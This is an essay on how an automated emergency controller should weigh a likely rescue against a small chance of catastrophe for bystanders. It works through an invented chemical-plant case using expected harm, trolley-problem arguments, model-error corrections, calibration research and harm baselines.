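# How a machine should weigh likely success against a small chance of catastrophe for bystanders in an emergency

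## The decision and the terms needed to describe it

Some machines have to act in emergencies without waiting for a person, and sometimes the action most likely to save the people in danger also carries a small chance of killing many bystanders. How a machine should choose in such a case is partly a question for moral philosophy, which studies what people owe one another, and partly one for decision theory, which studies how to rank options whose outcomes are uncertain. Engineers face the same question when they write the rule the machine will follow. Much of the philosophical writing concerns self-driving cars. Its arguments also apply to other machines, though sometimes with changes, and an invented case with fixed numbers makes it easier to see what they imply.

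### Two options at a chemical plant

A fire has trapped five workers in a chemical plant. There is no time to consult a supervisor, and an automatic controller has to select one of two options. Option A is to act now. Option B is to wait for the fire crew. The plant's engineers supplied these figures in advance:

| Option | Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
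| A: act now | Nobody dies | 94.5% | 0 | 0 |
| A: act now | The five workers die | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| A: act now | The workers live, but a toxic release kills 200 people in nearby streets | 0.5% | 200 | 1.00 |
| B: wait | Everybody lives | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B: wait | The five workers die | 40% | 5 | 2.00 |

The last column adds up to 1.25 expected deaths for option A, acting now, and 2.0 for option B, waiting. Waiting can kill at most five people. Acting now cuts each worker's chance of dying from 40% to 5%, but it also creates the only danger to anyone outside the fence. That outcome has a 1 in 200 chance of happening and accounts for four-fifths of option A's expected deaths.

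This is an *emergency*, meaning that serious harm is near and there is too little time for the usual consultation. The 200 people in the streets are *bystanders* because they did not cause the fire, are not among the people the controller is trying to rescue, and have not agreed to bear any risk. Living near a plant does not count as agreement here. The workers are not bystanders, even if they are blameless, because the controller is trying to rescue them. A *catastrophe* is an outcome in which one decision kills many bystanders at once, and the release is the only catastrophe in the table.

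The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates five common technical senses of "risk", and all five apply to the plant. The word can mean the release itself, its cause (acting now), its probability (0.5%), or its probability multiplied by its severity (one expected death). In the fifth sense, decision theorists say a choice is made "under risk" when the probabilities are available, and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. Where the difference between these senses matters, "probability" and "expected harm" are safer terms.

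A *probability* can be objective, meaning how often something happens, or subjective, meaning how strongly someone believes it will happen. The 40% for waiting might rest on records of how long fire crews take. The 0.5% for a release is more likely to be an expert's judgement about something that has never happened at this plant, and such estimates need continual revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost every real decision is, strictly speaking, one under uncertainty, and that treating the probabilities as known is a simplification. This simplification is deliberate in the table, but an engineer at a real plant might be willing to give only a range for the probability of a release.

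*Expected harm* is the harm in each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Option A's expected harm is an average of 1.25 deaths, but any single use kills either nobody, five people, or 200.

An average also hides who bears the danger and whether the choice is judged before or after the outcome. Judging a choice *ex ante* means judging it by people's chances before anybody knows the outcome. If a release would always reach the same 200 people, option A gives each of them a 0.5% chance of death where waiting gives them none, and it lowers each worker's chance of death by 35 percentage points. Judging *ex post* means judging by what the outcomes do to people, and in one of A's outcomes many residents die. The two approaches can give different verdicts even in very simple cases. Suppose that one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either.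 One person is hurt whether we toss a fair coin or simply pick someone, so the two procedures are equally good ex post. Ex ante, the coin seems fairer because it gives each person an equal chance of avoiding the harm. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses this pair to show that a rule which counts only the value and probability of each outcome cannot distinguish the two procedures.

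The remaining distinction is between *doing* harm and *allowing* it. If option A ends in a release, the controller's action has killed 200 people. If the controller waits and the workers die, the fire has killed them and the controller has failed to prevent it. The 5% branch of option A is less clear, since the workers might die despite the attempt or because of it. Philosophers have long disputed whether this distinction matters morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree.

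### Which option is better, and whether the machine may take it

Showing that option A is better may not be enough to show that the controller is permitted to take it. In a standard example, known as Transplant, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Killing the patient would leave the fewest dead, yet most people judge that the surgeon must not do it. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, cites this case against engineers and psychologists who think a self-driving car's only moral task is to avoid harm.

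An action can also be permissible without being required. In another of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and sparing the crowd. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because requiring it to kill would be too demanding. So there are at least three possible verdicts on option A: it is forbidden, permissible but not required, or required.

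Two critics of option A might both want the controller at the plant to wait, but for different reasons. One might accept that option A is better, because fewer deaths are expected, but hold that a moral constraint, in this case a duty towards the residents, rules it out. The other might deny that option A is better, on the ground that a rare disaster should count for more than it adds to the expected number of deaths. If the 200 residents were themselves trapped in the fire and among the people being rescued, the first objection would no longer apply, because they would not be bystanders, but the second still would.

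### What changes when a machine decides

A human supervisor would have seconds to decide, and people would forgive many mistakes. The controller follows a rule that somebody wrote months or years earlier, with time to think and argue but without knowing which fire it would apply to. Frances Kamm imagined a similar case in 1996, as Nyholm (2023) recalls in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Someone must program her driverless ambulance in advance either to always put speed to the hospital first, even where that means running into pedestrians, or never to do so. Whoever writes the program is choosing a policy without yet knowing which people it will save or kill.

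Thoma points out that a person rarely faces such an emergency more than once, but a designer settles how every copy of a machine will act, and has to be explicit about it. Her example is an automatic rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will save one person for certain. At the other, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects that many people would take the certain rescue, and she finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But suppose someone fixes a hundred such choices at once, all the same way and with independent outcomes. Insisting on the safe policy then looks unreasonable, because it saves exactly 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

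She concludes that the answer depends on whom the machine acts for. If it acts for an individual user, it may need to be risk-averse, accepting a somewhat worse average outcome to avoid the worst ones. If it acts for designers or regulators, who control many copies, it should be risk-neutral and consider only the average outcome.

The plant is a harder case for this argument than the rescue centre because its danger is rare and large. Over a hundred independent fires, always acting leads to 125 expected deaths and always waiting to 200. There is a 61% chance that none of the fires ends in a release, but about one chance in three that always acting kills more people than always waiting, since a single release is usually enough to cancel the advantage. That chance falls below 1% only after more than two thousand fires, which is more than any maker of plant controllers is likely to see. Assuming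 independence also favours the argument, because copies of one program share their mistakes, and engineers who set the chance of a release too low at one plant have probably done so at all of them.

A rival view is that users should choose the machine's attitude to risk for themselves. Thoma takes this view seriously because reasonable people differ about risk, and on a liberal view neither a company nor the state should impose one answer on them. The view may have merit for a car's owner, but it seems weak at the plant, where the owner's choice of setting would determine the danger to 200 people who neither own the machine nor asked for it.

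### Trolley problems as a guide

Many discussions of machines that must choose between lives begin with the trolley problem. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone at a switch diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. On Keeling's definition, such cases involve a choice between two actions with known consequences, and neither action can satisfy the interests of everyone affected.

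Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 that a real machine does not know what the consequences of its actions will be. In a passage that Keeling quotes, they called reasoning about risk "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". The plant example supports their objection. If the engineers knew that acting now would cause the release, nobody would choose to act, because that would kill 200 people to save five. Nobody would wait if the engineers knew that acting would save the workers and harm no one. The decision is difficult only because they don't know which of these outcomes would follow.

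Nyholm and Smids also object that teachers of the trolley problem ask students to set aside legal and moral responsibility, which is among the first things people ask about after a real crash. Nyholm repeats this objection in his later chapter. Other philosophers have added that fault changes who should bear the risk. Antti Kauppinen argues that a person whose recklessness caused the emergency may fittingly bear more of the risk than someone who took every precaution. The plant example excludes the question of fault because a bystander, by definition, did not cause the emergency, but the question would arise if the workers had started the fire by ignoring a safety rule.

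Keeling's reply is that trolley cases were never meant to be forecasts. No real gas satisfies the ideal gas law, and the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in a great many real gases. In the same way, a case with certain outcomes can isolate one factor, such as the difference between killing and letting die, and show whether it matters. He sets this within the usual model of choice under risk. There is a set of possible worlds, and nobody knows which is actual. Each action leads to some outcome x in each world ω. A utility function u gives the moral value of each outcome, a credence function cr gives the degree of belief in each world, and the best-known decision rule selects the action with the largest sum

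Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ).

Keeling argues that trolley cases bear only on u. They help to settle what makes an outcome bad, which must be settled whether or not there is risk, because an average of values means little until the values are specified. In his account, an outcome may include how a death came about, so u can rank a death that the machine caused below one that it failed to prevent.

This reply is useful when applied to the plant, though its results conflict. Philippa Foot, who devised the original trolley case, explained the verdict on Transplant by a conflict between a negative duty not to kill and a weaker positive duty to help. Option A involves the same conflict, which counts against it. Under Kamm's principle, it matters whether the victim's death is a means to saving the others or merely part of the same event that saves them. Unlike the surgeon, who needs the patient to die, nobody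 at the plant needs the residents to die, so by this test the release is more like the trolley's side track than like Transplant. Both distinctions are useful to anyone writing the controller's rule, and it is hard to see how a list of probabilities could have revealed either.

Keeling also concedes that trolley verdicts make poor instructions for a machine, because an algorithm built on them would presuppose knowledge that the machine does not have. In his view, they offer an account of what makes an action right, which engineers can then use in the design. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, shows how much the verdict and the instruction can differ. Lawlor grants that one should divert the trolley, but concludes that a self-driving car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving would put others at risk. The argument depends on how law and morality distribute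 responsibility. A similar argument might well support waiting at the plant.

The weak point in Keeling's reply is its sharp separation of what outcomes are worth from how to reason about their chances. This treats the 0.5% chance as a matter for decision theory, with no moral question left. Thoma names Keeling among those who make this assumption and calls it mistaken, because reasonable people disagree morally about how cautious to be with other people's lives, even when they agree about the value of every outcome. That seems right, and the plant case supports it. Two engineers could agree that all lives count equally, that killing is worse than letting die and by how much, and that every figure in the table is correct, yet still disagree about whether the controller should act. Nyholm himself now recommends using the trolley comparison as one method among several, which is about as much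 as we should rely on it here.

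## Listing the options and estimating the chance of the worst outcome

The choice at the chemical plant depends on which options the engineers list in the table and on the estimated 0.5% chance of a release, which nobody has been able to check against experience.

### Waiting, and a third option

Waiting is one of the controller's options, and it brings a 40% chance that five people die, the highest chance of any death in the table. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, also treats doing nothing as one option among others. Waiting can be dangerous on the road too, because a stopped car can still be in somebody's way. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that replaces a simulated self-driving car's chosen trajectory with a safer one when it predicts a collision. Of the car's 31 collisions with other road users, 9 happened while it was standing still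 or nearly so, not counting cases where something hit it from behind.

The engineers could also add option C, which is to sound a warning in the nearby streets and act ten minutes later. The delay is bad for the workers, but most residents would be indoors or gone if a release then occurred.

| Option | Chance that the five workers die | Chance of a release | Deaths in a release | Expected deaths |
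|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: act now | 5% | 0.5% | 200 | 1.25 |
| B: wait | 40% | none | none | 2.00 |
| C: warn, then act | 15% | 0.5% | 20 | 0.85 |

Option C has the lowest total. Even if the warning works less well than the engineers hope, C's total stays below A's as long as a release after the warning would kill fewer than 100 people.

A controller can select C only if it is connected to a siren. Li and colleagues found a similar limit in an earlier design, which re-ranked the trajectories on the car's final shortlist. It avoided one of 19 simulated collisions with pedestrians who stepped into the lane. In the other 18, the car's planner had discarded every safe speed before the re-ranking began. Their later design draws its candidates from an earlier stage and always includes stopping as an option.

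People drop options too, especially when they think time is short. In February 2023 a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, and fires heated tank cars full of vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that can cause cancer. The railway, Norfolk Southern, and its contractors feared that the chemical was polymerising, a reaction that gives off heat, and that a car would explode. They wanted to blow open five cars and burn the contents. *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release*, a digest of the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says that the incident commander had 13 minutes to decide and heard one expert view. The manufacturer had concluded that the chemical was not polymerising, but nobody told him. The digest lists alternatives including burning the gas off slowly through a pipe and, at least at first, doing nothing,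 because four of the five cars had been at about room temperature for hours. The contractors wanted to start by 3 p.m. because of the weather, but that deadline was not firm, and they detonated the charges more than an hour and a half after it.

The people who made the decision dispute parts of this account. Ohio's governor and the hazardous-materials experts have said that their information that day pointed to a probable explosion (*Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Norfolk Southern said in a statement that it had considered every alternative and that polymerisation was only one of its reasons (quoted in *NTSB issues 31 new recommendations in wake of East Palestine wreck*, FreightWaves). Even so, the commander needed the manufacturer's view, because a lower chance of explosion would have made waiting attractive. At the plant,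 the equivalent mistake would be setting the 40% for waiting too high.

### How small the chance of a release has to be

Write p for the chance of a release. The expected deaths are then 0.25 + 200p for option A, 0.75 + 20p for option C, and 2.0 for option B. A *break-even value* is a value of p at which two of these totals are equal, and there are three:

- A beats B while p is below 0.875%.
- C beats B while p is below 6.25%.
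- A beats C while p is below about 0.28%.

Acting now is therefore the best of the three options only if the chance of a release is below about 1 in 360. If the true chance is a little under twice the engineers' estimate, A is worse than waiting, but C would still be better than waiting even if they were wrong by a factor of twelve.

### Where the estimate comes from

Engineers have several ways to estimate the chance of something that has never happened at their plant. A *fault tree* starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Suppose a release requires both a stuck relief valve and a failed scrubber, the device that absorbs escaping gas. If each has a 7% chance of failing in a fire, and the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%. An *event tree* starts from the action and branches forward to the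 possible outcomes, which depend on factors such as the wind direction and the number of people outdoors. The engineers might have arrived at 200 deaths this way.

A third method is simulation, where a computer models the fire thousands of times under varied conditions and counts how many runs end in a release. The estimate can't be more accurate than the physics in the program. Launch-safety analysts use a similar method for debris from failing rockets.

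Accident records seldom contain the worst outcome, but they may contain near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how traffic researchers use near misses to estimate the chance of a collision. They measure how close vehicles came to colliding, fit a curve to the closest encounters, and extend the curve to the point of contact. Anis and colleagues did this in 2025 with data from self-driving cars' sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Plant engineers could do the same with the highest pressures in past fires, extending the curve to the pressure at which a vessel bursts. They would have to assume that disasters are more extreme versions of near misses, so their estimate would leave out a release that starts with an unnoticed crack.

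Testing takes many trials. If the chance of a release is p, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the engineers to be 95% confident that p is below 0.875%, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.875%, which takes about 340 trials without a release. If one release occurs, they need about 540 trials in total. To show that A also beats C, they would need almost 1,100 trials without a release.

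Even a sound design would probably fail the test. If the true chance of a release is 0.5%, as the engineers believe, 340 trials will pass without one only 18% of the time. Telling 0.5% from 0.875% with reasonable reliability takes roughly three thousand trials. Records of about sixty fires would usually be enough to tell a 40% chance that waiting kills the workers from the 25% at which A is no longer better than B. So the engineers can check their figure for waiting fairly easily but can hardly check the one for a release. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a similar point about the parts of a car that detect objects: the more reliable the component, the more data it takes to estimate its failure rate, so engineers should state how uncertain the estimate is. The trials would also have to be simulations or tests of single components, since no plant will set 340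 real fires, and repeating one easy fire 340 times would provide little evidence.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability always has a hidden condition. It is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound" (not the plant's option A), the chance that matters is

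P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

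An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the model failed. The designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As evidence of calculation errors, Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, despite having every reason to be careful. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if the papers were closely scrutinised, and retraction catches only some serious errors.

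The main examples are particle colliders. One safety analysis put the chance that a collider would create a runaway form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. It had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The analysis did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed only after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was lower, so a flaw in an analysis does not always mean that it missed a danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to law. It discusses a physicist's estimate that the chance of a collider's black holes causing a disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰, and how sure anyone can be of the assumptions behind such a number.

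The plant needs much less extreme figures for the argument to matter. Say the engineers allow a 2% chance that their model of the release is wrong, and a 20% chance of a release if it is. Then

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.49% + 0.40% = 0.89%.

This is above the break-even value of 0.875%, so the choice between A and B reverses. Acting now leads to 2.03 expected deaths, while the figure for option C rises only to 0.93.

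The reversal is narrow. If the 20% were 19%, A would still be just ahead, and a similar 2% doubt about the fire crew could put the total for waiting anywhere from 1.96 to 2.06. It would be fairer to call A and B level. Still, a modest doubt about one model is enough to remove A's initial advantage of three-quarters of an expected death.

Allowing for an error in the model can raise the estimated chance of a release far more than it can lower it, although an error could just as well mean that the danger is smaller than the engineers thought. If the model is wrong and a release is impossible, the overall chance falls from 0.5% to 0.49%. If the model is wrong and a release is certain, it rises to 2.49%. Ord and colleagues accept that errors can go either way for ordinary probabilities, but they argue that when the calculated chance is extremely low, nearly any other value is higher. Because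 0.5% is not extremely low, their argument is not enough here without the calculation above.

Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt left by the first. This is their answer to another objection, that no analysis can be reassuring because any analysis might contain an error. A later collider study gave three reasons why black holes would be harmless, each of which would still hold if the one before it failed. A second team at the plant could use a different model to provide an independent analysis for the controller, though this would help only if the two teams didn't make the same mistake.

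### Safeguards that fail together

The fault tree above multiplied two 7% chances, which is correct only if the valve and the scrubber fail independently. If they share a power supply, a single fire could disable both. If this happens in 1% of fires, the chance of a release is about 1.5%, three times the original figure, and acting now is clearly worse than waiting. A shared failure in only one fire in 260 would make acting now and waiting equally bad. With a shared failure in 1% of fires, option C is still better than waiting if the siren has its own power supply, with about 1.05 expected deaths. If the siren uses the same supply, it stays silent in exactly the fires where both safeguards fail, and option C is worse than waiting, with about 2.85 expected deaths.

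Engineers who model self-driving cars have begun to account for the way one failure can make another more likely. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) assumes that when the sensors detect a hazard correctly, the software that chooses the car's movements fails once in 100,000 or once in a million hazards. In some runs, the assumed rate rises to one in a thousand when the sensors don't detect the hazard correctly. This had little effect on overall safety because the model also assumed that detection seldom fails. These rates are inputs to a simulation, so they illustrate how failures can be linked but are weak evidence of how often real systems fail together.

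*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested how such links affect a robot's beliefs by adding a hidden event that corrupted several of its observations at once. Under heavy corruption, the robot's single best guess about its surroundings was right as little as 3.8% of the time. A set of possibilities, chosen to have a combined probability of 90%, still included the truth in 84% to 98% of cases. The probability that the robot assigned to this set was wrong by no more than 4.4 percentage points. An error of that size is good for a 90% set, but it is nearly nine times the chance of a release at the plant.

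### How well learned systems predict rare events

In many machines, the probabilities will come from a system trained on data. Such a system is *calibrated* if the events to which it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. It can be well calibrated on average and still misjudge the chance of rare events, because they hardly affect the average.

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of model for UK wind speeds, from simple formulas to flexible neural networks. None gave reliable probabilities for extreme winds, and the extra flexibility did not help. Training the models with a penalty for errors on extremes improved their forecasts of extreme winds but worsened those of ordinary winds. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) similarly reports that models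 predicting which event will happen to a patient first tend to be less well calibrated on the rarer events. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that large pretrained forecasting models that were overconfident overall were more so in the outer tenths of their forecasts. It left the one-in-a-thousand level to later work, and the plant's 0.5% is much closer to that level than to one in ten.

Li and colleagues give the most useful figures for driving. Their system predicted the collision risk of many sample trajectories, all at constant speed, and they compared the predictions with what other road users went on to do. The predictions were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. In the middle of the range, they were mostly too high. Where the predicted risk was 35%, for example, collisions occurred 24% of the time. But when the car relied on its own sensors, 7.1% of the trajectories with a predicted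 risk of zero ended in a collision. Adding roadside sensors cut this to 2.9%, which suggests that the car mainly missed dangers its own sensors could not detect. The trajectories were artificial, so these figures are not crash rates, but they show that a system can be cautious on average and still miss some dangers entirely.

An engineer couldn't use an average error of 7 percentage points to judge an estimate of a 0.5% risk. *Beyond the Cube* (2026), a paper on collisions between objects in orbit, uses measures better suited to small probabilities, including the ratio of predicted to observed collisions and the share of real collisions to which the method had assigned zero probability.

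Confidence scores are less reliable in emergencies, because smoke, heat and damaged equipment are unlikely to look like the training data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, reports that calibration often breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, with confidence sometimes too high and sometimes too low. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that heavy rain or snow can cause this, and that adjustments made on ordinary data do not carry over. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment in fog where recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Systems can also fail to predict unusual events. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a forecaster that was built for rare manoeuvres but predicted that a reversing car would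 drive forwards. Misreading an unusual event can kill or seriously injure someone, as when a Cruise robotaxi misjudged a collision in 2023 and dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

One partial remedy is to calibrate dangerous cases separately, so that the many safe ones do not dominate the calibration. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this and guarantees that its monitor will seldom miss an unsafe trajectory, provided that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. That assumption is the one most likely to fail in a fire. A machine also cannot rely on low confidence alone as a sign of danger. In a test with several robots, *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) found that the detector's confidence accounted for 9% of the variation in risk, while the distance to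 the nearest obstacle accounted for 37%.

### When only a range is defensible

The engineers may still be unwilling to name a single probability. If they keep their 2% doubt about the model but have no idea what would happen if it is wrong, the calculation above gives a range from about 0.5% to 2.5%. They should first check whether one option is best throughout that range. As long as the siren works, Option C is best, because it beats both alternatives from 0.28% to 6.25%. Avoiding the need to settle on an exact figure may be the best practical reason to look for a third option.

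If the siren is broken and only A and B remain, the engineers need a rule for choosing between them. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) lists several from decision theory. One compares the options at the least favourable probability in the range. At 2.5%, acting now leads to 5.25 expected deaths and waiting leads to 2.0, so the controller should wait. Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares how much worse each option could be than the best available one. Acting could lead to as many as 3.25 more expected deaths than waiting, and waiting to at most 0.75 more than acting, so the controller should again wait.

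The worst-case rule and minimax regret can disagree. If the chance of a release is between 0.1% and 1%, acting now leads to 2.25 expected deaths at the top of the range, and the worst-case rule still favours waiting. Minimax regret favours acting, because acting leads to at most 0.25 more expected deaths than waiting, while waiting could lead to 1.55 more than acting. A cruder rule, *maximin*, ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes, 200 deaths against five. It would forbid acting even if the chance of a release were one in a billion, which seems far too strict for a rescue system.

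Using the worst case in a range requires somebody to decide where the range ends, and a person who fears a release can always propose a higher figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the more general worry that a large enough imagined disaster could rule out almost anything. The best protection is to ask for a reason for each end of the range, such as a particular way the model might fail. The engineers should also give a range for waiting, or they will compare the worst case for one option with the average for the other.

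### What counts as harm

Expected deaths are easy to count, but "harm" usually means making somebody worse off, and that requires a baseline. Beckers and colleagues give a formal definition. Let u be the value of an outcome to a person, and let d be a *default utility*, the level that the person could normally expect. If choosing one action rather than another causes outcome o rather than outcome o′, then the harm relative to that alternative is

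max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

The harm of the action is the largest such value among all the alternatives. Nobody is harmed by missing an outcome that was never available, or by failing to get more than the default.

The surgery example from Beckers and colleagues shows that the choice of default utility, d, can change which option does less harm. Medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery gives a complete cure, worth 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient, and death is worth 0. Surgery has the higher expected utility whenever p is below a half. If the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery also does less harm. But if the patient has grown used to the medication, 0.5 may be a reasonable default. Medication then does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.5p, so minimising harm means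 refusing the operation. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it reflects the view that one should not gamble when a good enough result is guaranteed. But it also means refusing surgery even when the chance of death is one in a million, and many patients would find that hard to accept.

The same switch is possible at the plant. Suppose a life counts as 1 and a death as 0, and the machine compares only acting now (A) and waiting (B). If the default for everyone is to be alive, waiting harms any workers whom acting would have saved. Assuming that the outcomes of the two options are independent, these are 95% of the workers who would die under B, so waiting has an expected harm of 1.9. Acting now has an expected harm of at most 1.25, so it does less harm. If the default for the trapped workers is instead death, because the fire would have killed them without a rescue, waiting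 harms nobody. Acting still puts the residents at risk, so it does more harm however small the chance of a release.

Beckers and colleagues object to a related choice by Richens, Beard and Thompson, who take doing nothing as the baseline for harm. The test case is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive. Compared with doing nothing, the first treatment never does harm and the second harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues instead compare each treatment with every alternative and take a cure as the default, so they find that the first harms 16% and the second 20%. They object that if doing nothing is the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The objection applies equally to a controller that always waits. Engineers install a rescue system because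 they expect it to get people out, so it is hard to defend a default that treats the workers as already lost.

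## Comparing options by expected harm

Once the engineers have a list of outcomes, a probability for each, and a measure of harm, the simplest way to compare the options is to choose the one with the lowest expected harm. For an option a with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, this is

EH(a) = Σ p(oᵢ | a) · h(oᵢ),

where p(oᵢ | a) is the probability of an outcome if the controller selects a, and h(oᵢ) is the harm in that outcome. If h counts deaths, these are the totals already worked out for the plant: 0.85 for option C (warn, then act), 1.25 for A (act now) and 2.00 for B (wait). The rule therefore ranks C first and B last.

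Anyone who wants the controller to follow this rule has to defend both averaging and counting harm in proportion to the number of deaths. The most famous argument for the rule supports only the averaging.

### What the axioms establish

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions that a consistent ranking of gambles should meet. In plain words, they are:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
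- *Transitivity*: if one gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- *Continuity*: if one death is worse than none, and 200 deaths are worse than one, then some chance of 200 deaths, with no deaths otherwise, is exactly as bad as one certain death.
- *Independence*: if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third gamble.

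Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose ranking meets these conditions ranks gambles as if by the average of some number, called *utility*, attached to each outcome. A person's preferences among gambles determine these utilities, except for the choice of a zero and a unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of rational choice, though it faces four major challenges: unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

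None of the four conditions requires utility to be proportional to deaths. Continuity requires that some chance of 200 deaths is as bad as one certain death, but it doesn't specify the chance. The chance is 1 in 200 if harm is the number of deaths, about 1 in 14 if harm is the square root of that number, and 1 in 40,000 if harm is its square. All three scales satisfy the axioms, but they rank the options at the plant differently. With the square root, A ranks first with an expected harm of 0.18, followed by C at 0.36 and B at 0.89. With the square, C ranks first at 5.75, followed by B at 10 and A at 201.

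So an engineer can use the axioms to show that the controller should average some quantity, but needs a further argument to show that this quantity should count each death equally, however many other people die.

### From each person's risk to a total

In 1955, John Harsanyi showed that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities under three assumptions: each person's own ranking of gambles meets the axioms of expected utility theory, society's ranking does too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. If we also assume that everybody counts equally and that death is an equal loss for each person, the weights are equal.

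At the plant, option A gives each of five workers a 5% chance of death and each of 200 residents a 0.5% chance. Adding these chances gives 5 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.005 = 1.25 expected deaths. On Harsanyi's assumptions, expected deaths are the total of the risks that individuals bear, and applying a square or a square root would distort that total.

Suppose the gas were replaced by a hazard that gave each resident an independent 0.5% chance of death. There would be a 63% chance of at least one death, but less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of more than five. Each resident's risk is the same as before, so on Harsanyi's assumptions the two hazards are equally bad, even though only the gas could realistically cause a catastrophe. Many people will want to resist this conclusion.

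The philosopher Christian Tarsney rejects the principle behind this result. In an example from *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026), a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two escape ships. Each ship works only if a particular physical theory is true, and the two theories are equally likely. One theory implies that the universe contains millions of other civilisations, and the other implies that we are almost certainly alone. The choice of ship does not affect any individual's chances. Tarsney still thinks it reasonable to prefer the ship that works if we are alone, because this makes it much less likely that the universe will end up with no intelligent life.

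If he is right, the way individual risks combine can matter in itself, and one of Harsanyi's assumptions must be rejected. Whether he is right seems to me the central question about expected harm at the plant, and we cannot answer it from the axioms.

### The long run

Another defence of averaging, which underlies Thoma's hundred rescues, is that it works well over many decisions. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* traces this defence to the law of large numbers, by which the average result over enough independent repetitions will almost certainly be close to the expected one.

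Unlike the axioms, this argument supports counting deaths one for one, because it concerns the actual number of dead. But it applies to long series of decisions and leaves open what to do in a single fire. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that decision-makers should treat very small probabilities as zero, partly because people live only once and make too few decisions for the results to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on a great many people's decisions, so a policy for all of them can produce better results even if no single life contains enough decisions. He admits this is not decisive, since a person might reasonably care about the good they themselves do.

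His reply works better for a manufacturer with thousands of controllers than for a plant with one. But a danger that arises in one fire in 200,000 will probably never appear in any company's records, so the long-run argument for using expected harm is weakest when very unlikely outcomes make up most of the total.

### When the remotest outcome decides

Under the rule, a 1 in 200 chance of 200 deaths counts the same as one certain death. If the engineers could remove the danger of a release by a method certain to kill one resident, option A's total would still be 1.25. Some people would think the certain death worse, because there is sure to be a victim, and others would think the possible disaster worse, but expected harm supports neither view.

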